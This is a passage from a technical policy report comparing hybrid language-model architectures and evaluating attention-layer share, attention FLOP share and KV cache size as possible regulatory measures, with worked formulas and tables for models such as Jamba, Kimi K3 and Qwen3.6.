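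Cooper and colleagues extend this to models of any depth. They prove that for every order of S and T layers, there is a task on which that order has an advantage over every other order with the same number of layers or fewer. A model with that order solves the task at size m without errors, using a window of m + 1 and a state that grows only with the logarithm of m. A model that lacks the same alternation of layer types needs a state, or messages between layers, that grow in proportion to m, or else a far longer window. A model that has the right alternation but lacks some of the repeated layers is worse by only a constant factor. For example, TTSS and TSTS both have 50 per cent attention, but TTSS needs far more memory than TSTS on the task built for TSTS, while TSTS needs only somewhat more than TTSS on the task built for TTSS.

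The theorem shows that no single order is best for every task, but it gives little indication of how often the difference matters. Cooper and colleagues designed the tasks to separate the orders, and they acknowledge that standard layers may not solve all of them efficiently. The attention layers also have limited windows. In the example above, full attention in the last layer could attend past the zeros to the list, so putting attention first would no longer help. The result therefore applies most directly to designs such as Samba, which have no full attention.

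Cooper and colleagues used a task they call segmented retrieval to see whether trained models show similar differences. The text consists of segments, like a series of short documents. The model must look up the token a fixed number of places back at each boundary, and at the end output the latest of these tokens that belongs to a given set. With two layers and a fixed memory budget, the TS model reached perfect accuracy in one setting, while no other order exceeded 50 per cent. They then trained all sixteen orders of four layers, three times each. The table gives the worst of the three runs for the orders in the second column and the best for those in the fourth.

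| Attention layers out of four | Attention before a fixed-state layer | Worst accuracy | No attention before a fixed-state layer | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None possible | – | SSSS | 12.5% |
| 1 | TSSS, STSS, SSTS | 100% | SSST | 34.5% |
| 2 | TTSS, TSTS, TSST, STTS, STST | 100% | SSTT | 51.6% |
| 3 | TSTT, TTST, TTTS | 100% | STTT | 70.6% |
| 4 | None possible | – | TTTT | 87.1% |

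Among orders in which no attention layer comes before a fixed-state layer, accuracy rises steadily with the number of attention layers. But an order with a single attention layer in the right place was more accurate than an order with four, because the budget leaves each of the four only a small window.

Most of this table is compatible with Bae and colleagues' advice to avoid attention at the front. An attention layer in the middle, as in STSS, still has fixed-state layers after it. The two studies conflict only on orders such as TSSS, which solved segmented retrieval perfectly, while a similar order did badly on ordinary text in Bae and colleagues' tests. The better order depends on the task, so a rule-maker could not resolve the conflict by prescribing a single order.

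Production hybrids that repeat a short pattern, such as Qwen3.5, have attention before fixed-state layers many times, so layer order would rarely distinguish them. Order matters more for architectures that an automated search might produce, since a search can try arrangements that no human team has released.

### How the two kinds of layers divide the work

Studies that disable parts of trained models help explain why adding attention layers has such uneven effects. Qiao and colleagues took their hybrids in which half the layers used full attention and limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. Long-context prediction became much worse when they limited the full-attention layers but changed only slightly when they limited the others, even when those were Gated DeltaNet layers, which can in principle carry information over any distance. Nearly all distant information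 in these small models therefore came through full attention.

Zeng and colleagues found the same abrupt dependence in Qwen3.5-9B. They cut the model off after each of its 32 layers in turn and had it choose among the eight values in the prompt. Its accuracy stayed at chance until they included softmax layer 19, which raised it to 67 per cent of the way from chance to the full model's accuracy. But performance on tests of general knowledge improved gradually with every few layers.

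The swaps between prompts showed that the Gated DeltaNet layers just before that softmax layer determine which pair it looks up. To find out how, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the softmax layer's query and its keys separately, as if those Gated DeltaNet layers were missing. The softmax layer picked the correct entry in only about half of the prompts with the altered query, but in all of them with the altered keys, so the Gated DeltaNet layers act mainly through the query.

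Removing only the first fixed-state layer cut recall to 5 per cent or less in every model that Zeng and colleagues examined closely, even though all the softmax layers remained. However, replacing the first group of fixed-state layers with a simple linear conversion of each token didn't reduce recall. This replacement did make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the recall test doesn't measure everything these layers contribute.

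Models with the same share of softmax attention layers vary widely in how much they depend on the group that sets the search target. When Zeng and colleagues removed that group from Qwen3.5 models, accuracy dropped to 6 per cent in the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 41 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter model, but stayed at 94 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* measures how removing all layers of one kind affects a model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing gives 25 per cent.

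| Model and measure | Complete | Without attention | Without fixed-state layers or parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, perplexity | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU | 48.9% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, MMLU | 56.8% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 both fell to the level of guessing on MMLU when either attention or the fixed-state mechanism was removed. Perplexity rose far more without the fixed-state mechanism. The comparison is uneven for Qwen3.5, because 18 of its 24 layers are fixed-state layers, which were removed together with their feed-forward networks, and only six are attention layers. Falcon-H1 gives a fairer comparison, because each layer kept its other mechanism and its feed-forward network. Its perplexity rose 53-fold without Mamba-2 and about threefold without attention.

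Accuracy figures mean little without control tests that remove randomly chosen layers. Removing 18 random layers from Qwen3.5 lowered average accuracy on five tests to 19.9 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent when the 18 fixed-state layers were removed. In four of five trials, removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of about 350, and removing the six attention layers was somewhat worse than that. The fifth trial removed the model's first layer and reached 204,370, which raised the average for all five trials to 41,154 and makes the loss of the attention layers seem mild by comparison.

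The position of attention also mattered within Falcon-H1. With attention removed from the middle third of its layers, the model solved none of 50 school-level mathematics problems. With the same number of attention parts removed from the last third instead, it solved 26 per cent. The complete model solved 40 per cent of a larger set.

The ablations remove parts from models that never learned to work without them. A model trained with fewer attention layers from the start can adapt, as the ratio experiments show. The ablations are therefore poor evidence for a minimum share of attention layers, but they do show that the models depend on both kinds of layer.

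### Production models

Developers of large models have not settled on one share of attention layers. According to Wang and colleagues, MiniMax scaled a hybrid with six or seven fixed-state layers for each attention layer to 400 billion parameters and kept its reasoning scores competitive. MiniMax then returned to full attention with M2, while Kimi, Qwen and GLM adopted attention in about one layer in four.

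MiniMax's reversal suggests that results from small hybrids may not carry over to large ones. It doesn't support a particular cutoff, because a company changes much more than the ratio from one model to the next, and may choose layers for reasons of cost or software support. A low share can still be enough for simple recall. The Granite 4.0 models that Zeng and colleagues tested, with softmax attention in only 10 per cent of their layers, answered at least 99 per cent of the basic eight-pair questions correctly.

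### Cutoffs the evidence supports

For a rule meant to keep models familiar, the best-supported cutoff is 100 per cent, so a model with any fixed-state layers should go through fresh interpretability work. Granite (10 per cent softmax attention layers) and Qwen3.5 (25 per cent) both rely on fixed-state layers to choose what softmax attention looks up. Qwen3.5's higher share does not restore the mechanism that researchers know from transformers. A share above 25 per cent might, but the circuit studies cover no hybrid with attention in half or three-quarters of its layers.

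A second cutoff, at zero full attention layers, would identify models likely to lose details from long texts. Both sets of ratio experiments show a clear change at that point, and the proofs about fixed-size states explain it. But a developer could satisfy this rule with one badly placed layer, and the RetNet hybrids show that even a quarter of the layers may not be enough. A regulator who cares about recall would learn more from testing recall at several text lengths than from counting layers.

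Values in between have much less support. Average recall in Wang and colleagues' models came close to the transformer's at one attention layer in seven, so that is a reasonable point at which to ask for additional recall tests. However, the averages come from four layer types at a single model size, and results differed between the layer types. The 25 per cent share of many current hybrids reflects a compromise between quality and efficiency. No experiment shows a change in behaviour at 25 per cent that would justify treating a model with 24.4 per cent differently from one with 25.8 per cent.

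If a minimum share of attention layers is meant to limit efficiency gains, the experiments show no natural cutoff, but they do show how such a minimum would affect developers. In Bae and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models, going from two attention layers out of 13 to seven out of 14 slightly improved the loss. A developer forced to make that change would end up with a model that was slower and used more memory, but was no worse in quality. Only a requirement for attention in every layer would have led to a worse model for the same amount of training data. For a given share, the effect on speed and memory depends on the length of the text and the design of the attention layers, neither of which the share measures.

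None of these experiments measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, so they do not support any threshold on the share of attention layers as a way to limit hidden reasoning.

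## Attention's share of computation as a measure

Two models with the same share of attention layers can use very different amounts of computation for attention, because the work in an attention layer grows with its width and with the length of the text. The attention FLOP share measures this work as the fraction of a model's arithmetic used to compare tokens and average their values. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The same model's share can be below 1 per cent on a short text and above 80 per cent on a long one.

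### The formula

Suppose a model generates one token at a context length of n. Let H be the query width, which is the number of query heads multiplied by the entries per head. Each attention layer then does two kinds of work that depend on the context:

1. It compares the new token's queries with n keys. Each comparison takes about H multiplications and H additions across all heads, so this step costs 2nH operations.
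2. It averages n values, which takes one multiplication and one addition per entry and costs another 2nH.

The total is 4nH per layer. Grouped-query attention doesn't reduce it, because each query head still computes its own scores even when several heads share keys. The softmax adds a few operations per score, which the usual counts leave out.

The rest of the model costs about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In a mixture of experts, N includes only the experts that the model selects. For a model with A attention layers,

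share = 4nHA / (2N + 4nHA)

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, use the same two terms for transformers.

Hybrids also have to update their fixed-size states, which takes a small amount of computation that 2N does not include and that doesn't grow with the context. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates about 7D² operations per token for a Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) head with D entries. Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers, each with 96 heads of 128 entries, so its updates take about 0.76 billion operations per token, compared with 208 billion for its 104 billion active parameters.

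Dividing the formula by 4HA makes the role of the context clearer:

share = n / (n + n½), where n½ = N / (2HA)

Attention takes half of the computation at a context of n½ tokens, so a model with a larger n½ reaches the same share at a longer context.

### Jamba and an all-attention model

Jamba has 4 attention layers, 12 billion active parameters and a query width of 4,096 (32 heads of 128 entries). Its n½ is 12 billion / (2 × 4,096 × 4), or about 366,000 tokens. The transformer in the comparison has the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 32 attention layers of the same width. Its n½ is about 30,500 tokens.

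| Context length | Jamba | 8-billion-parameter transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| 4,096 | 1.1% | 11.8% |
| 32,768 | 8.2% | 51.8% |
| 131,072 | 26.4% | 81.1% |
| 262,144 | 41.7% | Beyond its limit |

A cutoff on this measure is meaningful only at a fixed context length. The transformer's share at 256 tokens is lower than Jamba's at 4,096, and far lower than Jamba's at 262,144. A developer who chose the length of the test prompt could therefore make a model with attention in every layer look less attention-based than a hybrid with attention in one of every eight mixing layers.

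At any given context length, attention takes a larger share of computation in the transformer than in Jamba. The share reaches 20 per cent at about 7,600 tokens in the transformer and about 91,600 in Jamba, so a cutoff of 20 per cent would separate the two models between those lengths. Both would be below the cutoff on shorter texts and above it on longer ones.

This dependence on length mattered little when contexts were short. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) mostly trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens and left the attention term out of their estimates of training computation. They considered it small for models whose width exceeds a twelfth of the context length. A model with a width of 4,096 meets that condition only for contexts shorter than 49,152 tokens, and many current models accept far longer texts.

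### Which operations to include

The formula applies to the newest token in a context of n tokens. Over a whole prompt, the average token attends to about n/2 tokens, which halves the attention term. Attention's share then drops from 41.7 to 26.4 per cent for Jamba at 262,144 tokens, and from 81.1 to 68.2 per cent for the transformer at 131,072 tokens.

Attention's share of computation is the same in training as in prompt processing, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it, both in the attention layers and elsewhere. Bae and colleagues include the halving when they count training computation. Their one-billion-parameter transformer has 16 attention layers of width 2,048 and was trained on 60 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. The halved formula gives 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, matching their reported total, and attention accounts for about 22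 per cent of them.

Published formulas differ by the same factor of two for another reason. Kaplan and colleagues give 2nH per layer, which matches the average over a prompt. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) uses that figure for generating text, where n is the number of tokens already in the cache. Its formula assigns all 2nH to comparing queries with keys and leaves out the averaging of values. A rule that referred only to "attention FLOPs" would let a developer pick the lower count.

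Another definition also counts the computation done by the projection matrices, which produce the queries, keys and values and convert the result back. Chen and colleagues list this computation separately from the comparisons. It doesn't depend on the length of the context, so including it means attention's share is at least about 17 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter transformer and 1.4 per cent for Jamba, even on the shortest prompt.

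| Context length | Jamba, with projections | Transformer, with projections |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| 4,096 | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| 131,072 | 27.4% | 84.3% |

The broader definition, which also counts the projections in attention layers, would keep the transformer's attention share from falling close to zero on a short prompt. But fixed-state layers also have projection matrices, often larger ones. In the models of Bae and colleagues, a Mamba-2 layer has about 25 million parameters and an attention layer about 10 million. Counting projections therefore measures the size of the attention layers rather than how much the model compares tokens. The two definitions give nearly the same share on long texts.

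The parameter count N also needs a definition. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that one influential study left out the embeddings (the table of vectors for the vocabulary) and another included them. Reading a vector from the input table takes no multiplication, so a FLOP measure should exclude that table but include the output matrix, which computes a score for every possible next token. Jamba's input table has about 270 million parameters, and excluding it raises attention's share at 262,144 tokens only from 41.7 to 42.3 per cent. The effect is larger in small models, where the table makes up more of the parameters.

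Multi-head latent attention (MLA) causes a larger discrepancy because software can compute the same result in two ways. It can expand each compressed vector into separate keys and values for every head or, as Chen and colleagues note, let all heads work on the shared compressed vector during inference. The second method saves memory but compares longer vectors. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's description of the model of the same name, gives 96 heads and 24 MLA layers. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 192 entries for an expanded key and 128 for an expanded value, compared with 576 and 512 for the compressed versions. The compressed method therefore takes 3.4 times as many operations.

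At a context length of 131,072 tokens, attention accounts for 48 per cent of Kimi K3's computation when it generates a token with expanded keys, and 76 per cent with compressed keys. For the average token of a prompt, with expanded keys, the share is 32 per cent. The model's weights and answers are the same in all three cases, so a rule would have to specify the method of calculation as well as the context length, or use whichever method the developer runs in practice.

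### Design choices that lower the share

A developer can change any term of the formula without changing the number of attention layers. The next table shows the effects of several changes on the two example models. The context length is 262,144 tokens for Jamba and 131,072 for the transformer, except where it is the term being changed.

| Change | Jamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 81.1% |
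| 8 query heads instead of 32, same N | 15.2% | 51.8% |
| Twice as many active parameters | 26.4% | 68.2% |
| Declared context of 8,192 tokens | 2.2% | 21.2% |
| Sparse attention, selection not counted as attention | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Sparse attention, selection counted | 4.8% | 25.1% |

Removing query heads lowers attention's share of computation only if the remaining heads are not widened, because the share depends on the heads' total width. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) compares a model with 12 heads to a hypothetical version with 4 wider heads and finds similar numbers of FLOPs.

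Developers already use fewer attention heads to save money. Kimi K2 has 64 heads per layer, half as many as DeepSeek-V3, whose design it otherwise largely follows. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that doubling the heads would add 83 per cent to the model's computation at 128,000 tokens and reduce its loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. Doubling the heads doubles the attention computation, so attention makes up 83 per cent of the total with 64 heads and would make up 91 per cent (166 of 183) with 128. Halving the heads thus saves 45 per cent of the computation but lowers attention's share by only eight percentage points, which makes the share a poor indicator of how much a design saves in a long context.

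Shaowei Liu, an engineer who worked on Kimi K2, gives the same reason for using fewer heads. The change halved the computation that grows with the square of the prompt length, and cut the parameters in the projection matrices from 10 billion to 5 billion. He says the harm to the model's loss was tiny compared with the gain from adding experts, though he is describing his own product.

To test the trade-off in small models, Chen and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer with 32 query heads per layer to a 1.8-billion-parameter one with 8. Their fitted curves predicted the same loss for both, but at 128,000 tokens the larger model needs 57.8 per cent fewer FLOPs per token. By their formula, attention's share of computation at that length is about 88 per cent in the smaller model and about 56 per cent in the larger. For one target loss, the best number of heads was 32 for a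 context of 8,000 tokens and 8 for 128,000. A developer who optimizes a model for long texts would therefore lower its attention share even if there were no rule to evade.

The lower share did not make retrieval worse. On texts of up to 8,000 tokens, the model with 8 heads found a hidden item 96.9 per cent of the time and the model with 32 heads 90.9 per cent. At 128,000 tokens both nearly always failed, scoring 6.7 and 5.2 per cent. The model with fewer heads also had 50 per cent more parameters, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of attention. But it shows that a model can do much less attention computation and still retrieve at least as well.

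*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* recommends moving parameters from attention to the feed-forward networks to speed up inference, which also lowers attention's share of computation. Adding active parameters without removing any lowers the share too, but increases total computation. Lowering Jamba's share from 42 to 20 per cent at 262,144 tokens would require raising its active parameters from 12 billion to about 34 billion, which would more than double its computation per token. Lieber and colleagues note that selecting more experts for each token raises the number of active parameters, so a developer could achieve part of this increase without adding any weights.

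Making a model larger can have the same effect. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes a successor with 94 billion active parameters. If only the parts outside the attention layers had grown, attention's share of computation at 262,144 tokens would have dropped to about 8 per cent. Larger models usually have more and wider attention layers too, which limits the drop.

If a rule measured each model at the longest context its developer declares, a developer could lower a model's attention share by declaring a shorter context, without changing the model. Lieber and colleagues trained Jamba on texts of up to a million tokens and released it with a limit of 256,000. Its attention share would be about 74 per cent at a million tokens and 42 per cent at 256,000, and declaring a limit of 8,192 would lower it to 2 per cent. Testing all models at the same length avoids this problem, provided that the rule also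 covers models with a shorter declared limit.

In a sparse layer that selects k tokens, the main attention step takes 4kH operations regardless of the text's length, but the indexer must still score all n earlier tokens. If the indexer's vectors have w entries in total, scoring takes 2nw operations per layer, because the indexer computes scores but doesn't average values.

The table assumes that each layer selects 2,048 tokens and has an indexer with w = 512, an eighth of the query width. In the transformer, selection takes 4.3 billion operations per generated token at a context of 131,072 tokens, four times as many as attention to the selected tokens. Attention's share of computation is 25 per cent if selection counts as attention and 5 per cent if it doesn't. At a million tokens, these shares would be 69 and 2 per cent, since only the indexer's work keeps growing with context length. If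 four layers shared one selection, as in GLM's June 2026 release, the share that includes selection would fall from 25 to 12 per cent at 131,072 tokens.

The computation that sparse attention uses to select tokens should count toward attention's share, because selection compares the new token with all earlier ones. Otherwise a developer could bring nearly any transformer below a cutoff by converting its full attention into sparse attention, even late in development. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) presents a method for doing this within a hundred training steps.

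### What the measure adds to a layer count

The FLOP share weights each layer by its computation, which rules out some of the easiest ways to manipulate a layer count. For example, adding four one-head attention layers to Nemotron 3 Ultra would bring its attention layer share to 25 per cent, but would raise its attention FLOP share at 262,144 tokens only from 48.4 to 48.5 per cent.

The measure also handles many of the layers that are hard to count. A layer that attends to m tokens with a query width of H adds 4mH to attention's total work. For a sliding-window layer, m stops growing once the window is full. Zamba's shared block adds its work 13 times, once for each use, and a layer with attention and Mamba-2 side by side adds only the work of its attention heads. The parameter term must also count the shared block's parameters 13 times.

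Measured by FLOPs, attention can still account for most of a hybrid's computation on very long texts after three-quarters of the attention layers have been replaced. At Kimi K3's maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens, attention takes 88 per cent of the computation with expanded keys and 96 per cent with compressed ones.

Attention's share of computation isn't a good test of whether a model is a transformer, because the share also depends on the model's width. Kaplan and colleagues describe a standard transformer with 12d² parameters per layer and a query width equal to the model's width d. Its n½ is 6d, so a wider transformer has a lower attention share at the same context length. With a width of 16,384 and 100 layers, such a transformer would have 322 billion parameters and an n½ of about 98,300.

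| Model | Share of mixing layers with attention | Attention FLOP share for generating a token at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter transformer | 100% | 81% |
| Kimi K3, compressed keys | 25.8% | 76% |
| 322-billion-parameter transformer | 100% | 57% |
| Jamba | 12.5% | 26% |

No cutoff separates the two transformers from the two hybrids, even at a fixed context length. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to keep models familiar. The large transformer uses well-studied softmax attention in every layer, yet it would rank below a hybrid that uses it in only one layer out of four.

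A rule meant to limit efficiency gains would work better if it used operations per token at a stated context length rather than attention's share of those operations. The share falls whether a developer reduces attention's computation or increases the computation in the rest of the model.

### How an inspector could measure it

An inspector with the configuration file can calculate attention's share of computation from the number of attention layers, the query width, the number of active parameters and the test length. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) uses this approach for Llama models. It counts only matrix multiplications and leaves out comparisons with later tokens, which efficient software skips.

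An inspector who can run the model but doesn't trust the file could count operations at two context lengths. In a model with full attention and fixed-state layers, the number of operations per generated token rises linearly with context length, and attention determines the slope. Jamba would need about 24.27 billion operations per token at a context of 4,096 tokens and 41.18 billion at 262,144, or 65,536 more for each additional token of context. Multiplying this slope by 262,144 gives 17.18 billion operations for attention at the longer context, or 41.7 per cent of the total.

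This test detects any computation that grows with the context, whatever the developer calls it, including sigmoid attention and the indexer of a sparse layer. It misses attention over full sliding windows and over the fixed number of tokens that a sparse layer selects, because the amount of computation is the same at both lengths. The inspector would need a trustworthy count of operations, which requires access to the software or the chips.

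Timing layers is easier than counting their operations, but it measures speed rather than the amount of computation. *Key-Value Means* (2026) times the mixing step of a single layer, from the end of the input projections until the layer has joined the outputs of its heads. An inspector could time each mixing layer this way. In that benchmark, at 32,768 tokens, a layer with compressed memory was about 30 times as fast as full attention when generating text but 4.6 times as fast when processing a prompt.

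Attention's share of the running time can be much larger than its share of the arithmetic, because loading the KV cache slows attention when a model generates text. Its share of the running time also depends on the chip and the number of users served at once. Chen and colleagues' smaller attention cut FLOPs by 57.8 per cent, which would make a model about 2.4 times as fast if speed depended only on arithmetic, but it was 1.6 times as fast on the chip they used.

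## Cache size as a measure

Because the KV cache takes up memory and slows text generation, a rule could classify models by cache size instead of layer count or amount of arithmetic. The usual figure is cache per token, the memory the cache gains with each token of context. Fixed-state layers add nothing to this figure, however wide they are.

### The two formulas

For a model with grouped-query attention (GQA),

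cache per token = A × 2 × K × D × b

where A is the number of attention layers, K the number of key-value heads in each layer, D the number of entries per head and b the number of bytes per stored number. The factor 2 covers the key and the value. With multi-head latent attention (MLA), each layer stores one compressed vector per token, so

cache per token = A × w × b

where w is the width of that vector, including the small key for position. The number of query heads, which strongly affects attention's share of computation, appears in neither formula. Raschka assumes 16-bit storage, or 2 bytes per number, in his cache calculations. The figures below use the same assumption except where noted. One KiB is 1,024 bytes, one MiB is 1,024 KiB and one GiB is 1,024 MiB.

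Jamba has 4 attention layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 entries. Storing both keys and values at 2 bytes per entry therefore adds 4 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 KiB, to the cache per token. At 262,144 tokens the cache reaches 4 GiB, which matches the 4 GB that Lieber and colleagues report for a 256K context at 16 bits. *Jamba-1.5* gives the same figure for Jamba-1.5-Mini.

Lieber and colleagues also list caches of 32 GB for Mistral 7B and 128 GB for the smallest Llama-2, two transformers with 32 attention layers each. Mistral 7B has the same number of key-value heads as Jamba but eight times as many attention layers, so its cache is eight times as large. Llama-2's cache is four times as large as Mistral 7B's because each of its 32 query heads has its own keys and values. Both transformers have an attention share of 100 per cent, so a layer count does not reflect this fourfold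 difference.

DeepSeek-V3 uses MLA, and each of its 61 layers stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, the cache grows by 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes (68.6 KiB) per token.

### Why cache size and layer share rank models differently

The table sorts eight models by cache per token, using the figures in Raschka's gallery and, for Jamba, the calculation above. The last column is the third multiplied by the fourth and by 2 bytes.

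| Model | Share of mixing layers with softmax attention | Attention layers | Numbers cached per attention layer | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 61 | 81 on average | 9.6 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20.0% | 12 | 512 | 12 KiB |
| Jamba | 12.5% | 4 | 2,048 | 16 KiB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.0% | 10 | 1,024 | 20 KiB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 100% | 36 | 320 | 22.5 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | 25.8% | 24 | 576 | 27 KiB |
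| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.0% | 16 | 2,048 | 64 KiB |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 70 | 2,560 | 350 KiB |

No cutoff on cache per token separates the hybrids from the transformers. A cutoff of 25 KiB would put DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Small 4, which use softmax attention in every mixing layer, in the same class as Jamba, a hybrid. It would also put Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6-27B, which use softmax attention in about a quarter of their layers, in the same class as MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a transformer. Raschka sorts models by cache size and labels every cache of up to 24 KiB "very low", though he intends the labels only for quick scanning.

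Mistral Small 4 has more than twice as many attention layers as Qwen3.6-27B, but its cache is about a third of the size. It uses MLA with a narrow compressed vector, and its 22.5 KiB cache over 36 layers works out to 320 numbers per layer. Qwen3.6-27B has four key-value heads of 256 entries in each attention layer, so it stores 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers per layer. Kimi K3 also uses MLA and has two-thirds as many attention layers as Mistral Small 4, but its compressed vector is 1.8 times as wide, so its cache is slightly larger.

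The two Qwen models have the same share of attention layers. According to Qwen, the 35-billion-parameter model has 10 attention layers with two key-value heads each, while the 27-billion-parameter model has 16 layers with four heads each. The larger model's cache is therefore less than a third the size of the smaller model's. Nemotron 3 Ultra is far larger than both but needs even less memory per token, because each of its 12 attention layers has only two key-value heads of 128 entries.

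DeepSeek V4 Pro owes its small cache to merging tokens. In 30 of its layers, every group of 4 tokens produces one entry of 512 numbers and an indexer key of 128 numbers. In the other 31 layers, every group of 128 tokens produces one entry of 512 numbers. The average growth is

(30 × 640 / 4 + 31 × 512 / 128) × 2 = 9,848 bytes per token

The 31 heavily compressed layers make up half the stack but contribute only 248 of these bytes. The model also uses the same vector as key and value, which halves the memory, according to vLLM. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro needs 10 per cent of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, at a context of one million tokens.

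MiMo-V2.5-Pro's high figure depends on counting its sliding-window layers as if they kept every token. Xiaomi's model description, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, lists 10 full-attention layers and 60 sliding-window layers, each with 8 key-value heads, 192 entries per key and 128 per value. Counted this way, the cache grows by 70 × 8 × 320 × 2 = 358,400 bytes, or 350 KiB, per token. Once the 128-token windows are full, only the 10 full-attention layers add memory, and growth drops to 50 KiB per token, which would rank the model below Qwen3.6-27B.

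### Lowering the cache without changing the layer count

A developer can reduce any factor in the formulas except the number of attention layers without changing the layer share. The next table shows several changes to Qwen3.6-27B and to Qwen3 8B, a transformer with 36 attention layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 entries. The MLA rows assume a compressed width of 576.

| Change | Qwen3 8B (100% attention) | Qwen3.6-27B (25% attention) |
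|---|---|---|
| None | 144 KiB | 64 KiB |
| One key-value head per layer | 18 KiB | 16 KiB |
| MLA instead of GQA | 40.5 KiB | 18 KiB |
| 8-bit storage | 72 KiB | 32 KiB |
| 4-bit storage | 36 KiB | 16 KiB |
| Each pair of attention layers shares one cache | 72 KiB | 32 KiB |
| MLA, 4-bit storage and shared pairs | 5.1 KiB | 2.3 KiB |

The transformer with all three changes, shown in the last row, would have a smaller cache than any model in the previous table. The table shows only memory use, and some of the changes would reduce accuracy or require further training. Lower precision is the easiest change to apply to a trained model because the developer doesn't have to change its layers.

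Developers already share caches between layers. The smallest Gemma 4 model has 35 layers, all with softmax attention, but only the first 15 produce keys and values, and the others reuse them. This reduces its cache from 42 KiB to 18 KiB per token. In Mistral Large 4, only 9 of the 72 attention layers reuse an earlier layer's cache.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines sharing, merging and low precision. Two of its 40 layers use only a sliding window, while the other 38 also attend to the whole context. Some of these 38 layers create a cache. Others reuse an earlier layer's cache but make their own selection of entries, and the rest reuse the selection as well. As a result, four caches serve all 38 layers. Three of them hold one entry for every two tokens and the fourth holds one for every token, with 640 numbers per entry:

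(3 / 2 + 1) × 640 × 2 = 3,200 bytes, or 3.1 KiB, per token

If all 38 layers kept their own caches at the same compression, the total would be 36.3 KiB. DeepSeek then stores each number in 4 bits, which would reduce 3,200 bytes to 800. The reported figure is 890 bytes because 4-bit storage also needs scales, which are extra numbers used to convert the stored values back.

DeepSeek reports that this is 1/437 of the cache per token of its first model, DeepSeek-V1, which implies about 380 KiB per token for the earlier model. The reduction required no fixed-state layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports only marginal losses from 4-bit storage and better overall performance than DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the new model has about twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller cache.

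Adding fixed-state layers lowers a model's share of attention layers but does not change its cache per token, so the cache measure cannot be manipulated in this way. Adding narrow attention layers does increase the cache. The four one-head layers that would raise Nemotron 3 Ultra's attention layer share to 25 per cent would increase its cache from 12 to 14 KiB per token. Each would add half as much cache as an existing attention layer, despite being far smaller.

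### Precision

Operators can store a model's cache at different precisions. Kimi K3 needs 27 KiB per token at 16 bits and 13.5 KiB at 8 bits, so a cutoff of 25 KiB would classify it differently at the two precisions. Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* lets users select the number of bits but warns that a given model or serving program may not support the selected format.

Calculating every cache at 16 bits would stop the choice of precision from affecting the measure, but it would also hide the savings from storing the cache at lower precision. By Raschka's 16-bit figures, the cache per token fell from 6.7 KiB in DeepSeek V4 Flash to 3.1 KiB in V4.1 Flash, a reduction of just over half. DeepSeek, which measures the cache as stored, reports a reduction of about three-quarters.

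Published comparisons of cache size can mix precisions without making this obvious. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's cache at roughly 2 per cent of what a design with 8 key-value heads would need at 16 bits. With 61 layers and heads of 128 entries, that design would need 244 KiB per token. V4 Pro's cache takes 9.6 KiB per token at 16 bits, which is about 4 per cent of that. Storing most of V4's cache at 8 bits would explain the difference.

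### Windows, fixed states and context length

Cache per token leaves out memory that does not grow with context length. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 60 sliding-window layers hold up to 37.5 MiB in total, and the fixed-state layers of a hybrid can hold more. Kimi K3's fixed states contain 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 numbers, which take up 207 MiB at 16 bits. Its cache grows by the same amount over about 7,850 tokens. Qwen3.6-27B's 48 fixed-state layers take up about 72 MiB.

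A rule could instead limit total memory for a text of a stated length. The next table shows this total, which is the sum of the growing cache, full windows and fixed states, all at 16 bits.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 22.5 MiB | 5.6 GiB |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 87.5 MiB | 12.5 GiB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 136 MiB | 16.1 GiB |
| Kimi K3 | 234 MiB | 7.0 GiB |

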